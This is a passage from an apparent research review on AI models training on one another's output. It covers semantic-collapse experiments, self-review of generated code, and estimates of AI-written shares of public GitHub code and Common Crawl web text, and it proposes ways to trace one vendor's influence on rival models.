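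In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of one model talked for 1,000 rounds with no set topic and no human participants. The researchers ran this experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured the distance in meaning between later text and the first ten rounds, where 0 means no difference. Over the last 500 rounds, this distance averaged only 0.19, although the models' vocabulary was still growing. Human discussions on Reddit scored 0.14 higher than model conversations of the same length on the same topics.

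Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored varied and coherent conversation. Mixing models from different families did not help. When they raised the temperature to 2, one model used 36 times as many different words as it did at 0, but the range of its meanings shrank. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because each one broke down into different nonsense.

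A single model that continued from its own text also levelled off in this way, so the narrowing doesn't require exchange between models. The models also didn't all end up alike, since a classifier could still identify which one had written a late passage. Kong and colleagues suggest that text from such conversations may already have lost variety before anyone trains on it. That could matter if agents write code and documentation together and publish the results. But narrowing is not inevitable when a model repeatedly processes its own text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which also keeps the weights fixed, notes that the behaviour of such chains does not rule out an increase in sentence diversity.

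### Why the results do not conflict

Across these experiments, exchanging output improved models, protected them from collapse and made them all the same. These findings can all be true, though they seem contradictory, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Are weights retrained? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Yes | Loss on each model's task | Models improved on one another's tasks and reached similar losses |
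| Hodel and West | Yes | Perplexity on human text | Four models did better than one over ten rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Distance between models' answers | Fell from about 20 to about 5 |
| Kong and colleagues | No | Distance from the start of the conversation | Levelled off at about 0.19 |

By a standard identity, the average squared error of a group of models equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance between them. Training the models on one another's output reduces the variance. The effect on the squared error of the average depends on whether the average moves toward or away from the true value.

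Suppose the human rate is 0.6, and two models have rates of 0.5 and 0.7. Their average equals the human rate, so their average squared error of 0.01 comes entirely from the difference between them. If training on each other's output moves both to 0.6, their error falls to zero. If it moves both to 0.8, perhaps because they share a bias, their squared error rises to 0.04. The models become identical in both cases, so similarity alone is not enough to tell whether the training did any harm.

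In Vu and colleagues' experiment, real data kept the average close to the truth, so the models became more accurate as they became more alike. A model can also extend its range by learning from others, even as the differences between models shrink. Initial differences help against model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety over many generations, because one model's output can make up for what another has lost.

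But models that train on one another's output may gradually lose the differences that make the exchange useful. Hodel and West measured how much perplexity varied across texts and models, treating more variation as a sign of more varied knowledge. Larger groups showed more variation, but it decreased between the first and last rounds in groups of every size.

### What the experiments leave untested

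The retraining experiments on text used models with at most 350 million parameters. Commercial models are probably thousands of times larger. Hodel and West's results suggest that size could make collapse worse when there are only one or two models, but a comparison of models with 125 million and 350 million parameters is weak evidence about models that large. The experiments also fine-tuned existing models on small datasets, whereas vendors usually train new base models on a wide range of text.

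In most of the experiments, models generated all the new data. Real crawls also bring in new human text, including text about libraries and events that did not exist when the previous models were trained, so the experiments probably overstate the risk of collapse. But none of the retraining experiments on text repeated the tuning for helpfulness or style that vendors apply to each new model. They therefore do not test whether retraining amplifies the vendors' shared tilt by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and may understate that risk. The models also contributed equally and retrained at the same time, whereas real vendors' models do not.

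None of these multi-model experiments trained models on code. The closest code experiments train each model on its own output. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) ran the original kind of collapse experiment on code for ten generations and warned that coding assistants might become less reliable and introduce subtle bugs. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, asked whether review could prevent this.

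Song and colleagues had a model write a pool of programs in each round, then trained it on 5,000 of those accepted under a review rule. They compared no review, fixed outside checks such as whether the code compiled, and review by the model itself. They mainly used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and repeated the comparison with three other families of code models. Under every rule, the models did worse on programming tests at the end than at the start. Outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. When the model gave its own programs a yes-or-no judgment, its acceptance scores rose while the programs became less correct.

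A model that reviews its own output may start to approve its own errors as it gets worse, whereas a fixed check stays equally strict. Review by a competitor's model would fall between the two, and its value would depend on how many errors the two models shared. Song and colleagues did not test that case.

None of the retraining experiments tested human review, since their outside checks were automatic. A developer who rejects a suggestion, fixes a bug or rewrites a function to suit a project adds information that a compiler cannot supply.

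## What real repositories and documents show

In the experiments, the researchers set the fraction of each corpus that models wrote. Nobody knows this fraction for the public code and text that vendors collect, so researchers estimate it by counting the traces that assistants leave or by training classifiers to recognize their output.

### Signed and unsigned code

When a coding agent saves a set of changes to a repository, called a commit, it often adds a signature, a line naming it as a co-author. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these signatures in 1,226 well-established GitHub repositories, leaving out ordinary bots. Between June 2025 and August 2026, five agents signed about 6% of the commits, which contained about 5.5% of the changed lines.

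The true assistant share must be higher, since users can turn signatures off and autocomplete never leaves one. The count also depends on which traces researchers look for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched an index of more than 180 million repositories for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The search found 28,154 commits from its bot account, but 850,157 when signatures in commit messages were also counted. In projects with at least one commit traceable to an agent, traceable commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

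Coding agents are spreading quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of them in October 2025. By February 2026, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, estimated 22% to 29% in a sample of 128,018 projects. In the median project with traceable agent commits, those commits made up 6.7% of all commits.

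New projects use agents far more. A follow-up study, *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces of agent use in at least 72% of them. The median share of traceable commits was close to 30%.

Agents probably wrote much of the unsigned code in these new projects too. Unsigned commits there add a median of 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects, and Robbes and colleagues find hidden agent work a more plausible explanation than a sudden jump in human output. A rough calculation shows how much hidden work this would take. Suppose people write commits of the same size in new projects as in old ones, unsigned agent commits are as large as signed ones (a median of 42 lines), and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Agents would then have written about 70% of the supposedly human commits. (The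 same mixture also reproduces the observed upper quartile, 116 lines.)

This figure is probably too high, because people starting a project from scratch also tend to add code in larger pieces. The sample may over-represent heavy users of agents, because projects needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months to qualify.

### Recognizing code by its style

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined the code itself instead of the signatures. They took Python functions written by people, mostly from 2018, had one language model describe each function in English, and had another write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the human-written functions from the AI-written ones. Given one of each, it rated the AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

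A classifier's raw count is misleading, because it misses some AI-written functions and flags some human ones. Daniotti and colleagues correct for both kinds of error:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

By the end of 2024, the corrected estimate of AI's share of new or heavily changed Python functions was about 30% for contributors in the United States, between 23% and 25% in France and Germany, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The American estimate was about zero in 2020, as expected before AI coding assistants were widely used.

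The correction relies on error rates from matched pairs of functions, and real commits are messier. When Horikawa and colleagues gave a detector only the code changes from real commits, it ranked an agent's commit above a person's only 72% of the time. All of Daniotti and colleagues' AI-written examples also came from OpenAI models, so the classifier may miss code from other vendors' models. Both problems would make the estimates too low. But if people have picked up assistants' habits, the classifier may mistake their code for an AI's, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also predate most of the growth in coding agents.

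### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of public text. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many vendors have used for training. It estimates that 24% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

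The study used two detectors. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labeled text, scored every page. Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to language models, scored only pages with some English. To measure false positives, the study ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022 and counted every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently often because of website templates.

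Missed AI text is a bigger source of uncertainty. On one benchmark, Open Pangram caught about 72% of AI-generated English text but only 36% of non-English text, and much of the benchmark text came from models released around 2023. The 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, accounts for uncertainty in the detectors' error rates, but not fully for newer models whose writing differs from the benchmarks.

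The share of pages also isn't quite the same as the share of text, because a page counts as an AI page even if an assistant only edited it. In one collection of essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models, the models contributed a median of 77% of the text. If assistants had written 77% of every AI page, and AI pages were as long as others, assistants would have written about 18% of all the text.

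Visokay and colleagues cite two narrower studies. Russell and co-authors found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. Graphite, a marketing company, found that the AI share of new English-language articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. This is consistent with the AI share of all pages still growing, because older pages gradually drop out of the crawl. For academic papers, the word counts described earlier show that assistants' vocabulary has spread, but not what fraction of the text assistants wrote.

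### From publications to training data

AI companies report much higher figures for their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their code. These companies' employees have unusually good access to coding agents and strong reasons to use them. More importantly, most of this code is private, so competitors cannot collect it. The figures also cover only new code, while a training set includes decades of old code.

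The definitions vary as well. Google's figure for October 2024 counted code that engineers had reviewed and accepted, and *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) puts it at more than a quarter of new code. Daniotti and colleagues note that their figure of 30% for American Python code was close to what Microsoft and Google claimed. But similar levels of use inside and outside these companies in 2024 don't mean that AI's share of public code has since risen to 75%.

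The assistant share s of a training set depends on how much older material the set contains and how the vendor weights it, so even a perfect measurement of new publications would not give s. Suppose 70% of the code in a vendor's training set predates assistants, and assistants wrote 40% of the rest. Then s is 0.12. If the vendor counts the newer code twice so that its model learns current versions of libraries, s rises to 0.18.

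Filtering can change s just as much. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites but only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. They found it on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages without English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. If a vendor weighted pages by PageRank, the study's measure of how central a site is in the web's network of links, the AI share would fall from 24% to between about 16% and 21%. This is a range because the study's text does not give exact shares for the middle groups of sites. A filter that favored predictable text would probably raise the share, since Binoculars uses predictability to recognize AI writing.

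A vendor would find it hard to remove unsigned agent code directly. In Horikawa and colleagues' main test, the best detector was correct for only a third of the commits it flagged. If the vendor discarded every flagged commit, two thirds of the discarded work would have no agent signature, and much of that would presumably be human.

People also change agents' code after publication. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests (proposed changes to a project) needed further changes. Some of these revisions made the code follow the project's conventions, so even text that an agent drafted may reflect human preferences.

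### Which vendors' assistants contribute most

Vendors rank differently depending on whether one counts commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared the commits they studied with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents. The table shows each agent's share in both counts and in Horikawa and colleagues' established repositories.

| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits, to late 2025 | Signed commits in established repositories, June 2025 to August 2026 |
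|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 87% | less than 0.1% | not counted |
| GitHub Copilot | 5% | 51% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 1% | 39% | 83% |
| Devin | 3% | 10% | less than 0.1% |
| Cursor | 4% | none found | 1% |

Codex and Cursor often work through pull requests, which projects may merge in a way that removes the agent's name from the commit. Claude Code usually commits directly and signs its commit messages. Therefore, neither a count of pull requests nor a count of signed commits gives the usage shares wᵢ that the theory needs, and adding the two would count some work twice.

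An agent's popularity can also be measured by the files that projects use to configure it. In the older projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, Claude Code was only slightly ahead of Copilot, but in the new ones it was about three times as popular. Codex was probably second in the new projects, though many of its users can only be identified by a file called AGENTS.md, which several other agents also read.

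An agent does not always correspond to one vendor in the theory's sense. Copilot and Cursor let users choose among models from several companies, so code labeled as Copilot's may have come from Claude. Web pages rarely name an assistant at all, and the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used are not designed to identify which one it was.

This uncertainty matters little for convergence, which in the running example depends only on s. It matters much more for steering, because a vendor's influence is s·wᵢ. At s = 0.24, a vendor's influence is 0.09 with 39% of usage and 0.20 with 83%. The uncertainty also affects amplification if the vendors have different tilts.

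### How much training data vendors share

The best evidence that vendors train on the same sources is several years old. According to Vu and colleagues' review, the GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi families all trained on parts of Common Crawl. Early Llama and Phi models also trained on data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can now write posts with any assistant.

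Vendors have since disclosed less. Meta named the main sources for the first Llama model, but described those for Llama 4 only as publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI named sources for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4. Vendors' training data probably still overlaps, since they still say they use public data, but outsiders cannot measure the overlap from these descriptions.

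The same review shows that vendors reuse old data. Microsoft trained Phi 2 on the public code and Stack Overflow posts it had used for Phi 1.5, plus filtered pages from Common Crawl. This resembles the pool analyzed earlier, which keeps all past data and converges slowly.

The EU's AI Act should reveal more about the overlap between vendors' training data. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must list the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped text. Comparing two summaries could show that vendors collected data from the same sites. It would not give s, because companies do not have to report what fraction of the scraped text an assistant wrote.

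### Have public code and text changed?

If assistants are influencing the corpus, their habits should appear in public code. The clearest change so far is in programming languages. Among projects with traces of agents, 10.5% of the new ones use Rust, compared with 5.3% of the older ones, while Java's share fell from 3.1% to 0.7%. Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its strict automatic checks give them detailed feedback. In that case, every vendor's agents would do better in Rust, and the vendors would have a shared bias toward it.

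But both groups in this comparison consist of projects that use agents, so it cannot show whether new projects without agents also moved towards Rust, which may simply have become more fashionable. The people who publish projects have changed too. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one developer created more of the agent-using projects than Microsoft did. Java may have declined in the sample because large companies, which often use it, started fewer of the projects.

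Daniotti and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing each developer with the same developer at other times. At the average American rate of AI use at the end of 2024, developers tried 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This counts against the idea that assistants restrict everyone to a few familiar tools, but it doesn't rule out convergence. If assistants introduced a million developers to the same library, each developer's range would widen while the corpus became more uniform. The study also can't rule out that developers turned to AI because they were starting unfamiliar work.

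The length of commit messages differs between vendors. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median message has 65 words for Claude Code, 36 for Cursor and 14 for Copilot. The median for commits without an agent signature rose from 7 words in 2020–21 to 8 in 2023–24 and 9 in 2025–26. People may have copied the longer style, but some of these messages probably came from agents that left no signature.

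A model's apparent habits can also come from the software around it. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on data from earlier months, and within ten months it became much worse at recognizing Copilot's commits, as fewer of them used a standard merge template. Khosravani and Mockus similarly found that Devin appeared to do different kinds of work depending on where they looked. 45% of its classified pull requests added features, compared with 21% of its classified commits.

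Projects can also make competing agents behave alike. If a file such as AGENTS.md contains an instruction to use pathlib, the agents that read it will write matching code even if none of their models trained on another's output.

Assistants may also affect the human-written part of the corpus. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that developers who rely on AI have less direct contact with library maintainers, which weakens one reason for sharing code publicly. If maintainers therefore published less, s would rise even if the amount of AI-written code did not.

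The changes in code and the earlier word counts for prose are consistent with one vendor's output having altered a rival's later model, but they do not show that it did. Fashion, shared tools, or users publishing what their assistant wrote could also explain them.

### What the measurements imply for the running example

For a large, mixed training set, a value of s between 0.05 and 0.35 fits the evidence best. The lower end is close to the share of signed commits in established repositories, and would also fit a training set dominated by old code. The upper end is slightly above the AI share of English-only web pages. This range is a judgment based on several imperfect measurements, not a statistical interval. New software projects may have a much higher share, shown as 0.70 in the table.

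The table uses the human rate of 0.6 from the running example. The third column assumes that all vendors share a tilt of 0.05. The last column assumes two equal vendors that have no tilt but account for their own effect on the corpus.

| Assistant share s | Rounds to cut a gap to a tenth | Model rate with a common tilt | Nash model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.653 | 0.603 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.666 | 0.619 |
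| 0.35 | 3 | 0.677 | 0.637 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.767 | 1.000 |

Within the main range, retraining converges quickly and steering has little effect. Sharing a corpus increases the effect of a common tilt by 5% to 54%. At s = 0.70, sharing more than triples the effect, and if two vendors steered, both would always write A. A new library whose public examples came mostly from agents could have an s this high even if the average across the corpus were low.

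The convergence figures assume a fresh corpus for each round. The size of any common tilt is even less certain than s, because no one has measured it for a particular coding convention across several vendors. If it were zero, there would be nothing to amplify.

The range may soon be out of date. If the AI share of web pages kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach half in late 2029. Retraining on a corpus that is half AI-generated would double a tilt that the assistants have in common.

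### How to trace one vendor's influence on another

A study could track a harmless coding pattern that first appears in one vendor's model, such as an unusual name for a temporary variable. Researchers would check that the pattern was rare in older public code and in rivals' current models, then measure its spread in public code and test whether it appears in rivals' later models.

Timing alone would not show that the habit spread from one model to another, because people might have started using the name for another reason and all the vendors' models might have learned it from them. Researchers could compare programming languages where the first vendor's assistant was popular with those where it was not. If public code carried the habit between models, it should appear in rival models mainly in languages where the first vendor had published a lot of code, and only in models trained on data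 collected after the habit spread.

They would also have to test the rivals' models in empty projects, because an agent can pick up a habit from the surrounding files or an AGENTS.md file without having learned it during training. Deliberate distillation is harder to exclude. One sign of it would be a rival's model adopting habits that the first vendor's model showed in private conversations but never in published code.

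The most convincing test would need a vendor to randomly choose half of a large set of little-used libraries and make its assistant use an unusual name more often with those. Fashion, human preferences and shared tools should affect both halves equally. If a rival's next model used the name more often with the chosen libraries, the first vendor's assistant must have caused the difference, though researchers would still need to find out whether it did so through public code or distillation.

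In the running example, suppose the vendor has 40% of usage and raises the assistant's rate by 20 percentage points with the chosen libraries. At s = 0.24, the rate in the corpus, and so in a rival's next model, should rise by about 1.9 points. If the habit started at a rate of 10%, researchers would need about 4,000 independent answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. At s = 0.05, the rise would be only 0.4 points, and they would need about 90,000 from each half. Answers about the same library are not fully independent, so the study would also need many libraries.

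Researchers without a cooperating vendor could train two copies of an open model, one on a full collection of public code and the other on the same collection with one agent's signed commits replaced by unsigned code of the same age, language and size. If only the first copy picked up the agent's habits, this would show that public code can pass habits from one model to another. It would not show how much competitors' models have already changed, because commercial vendors may filter and weight the same code differently.
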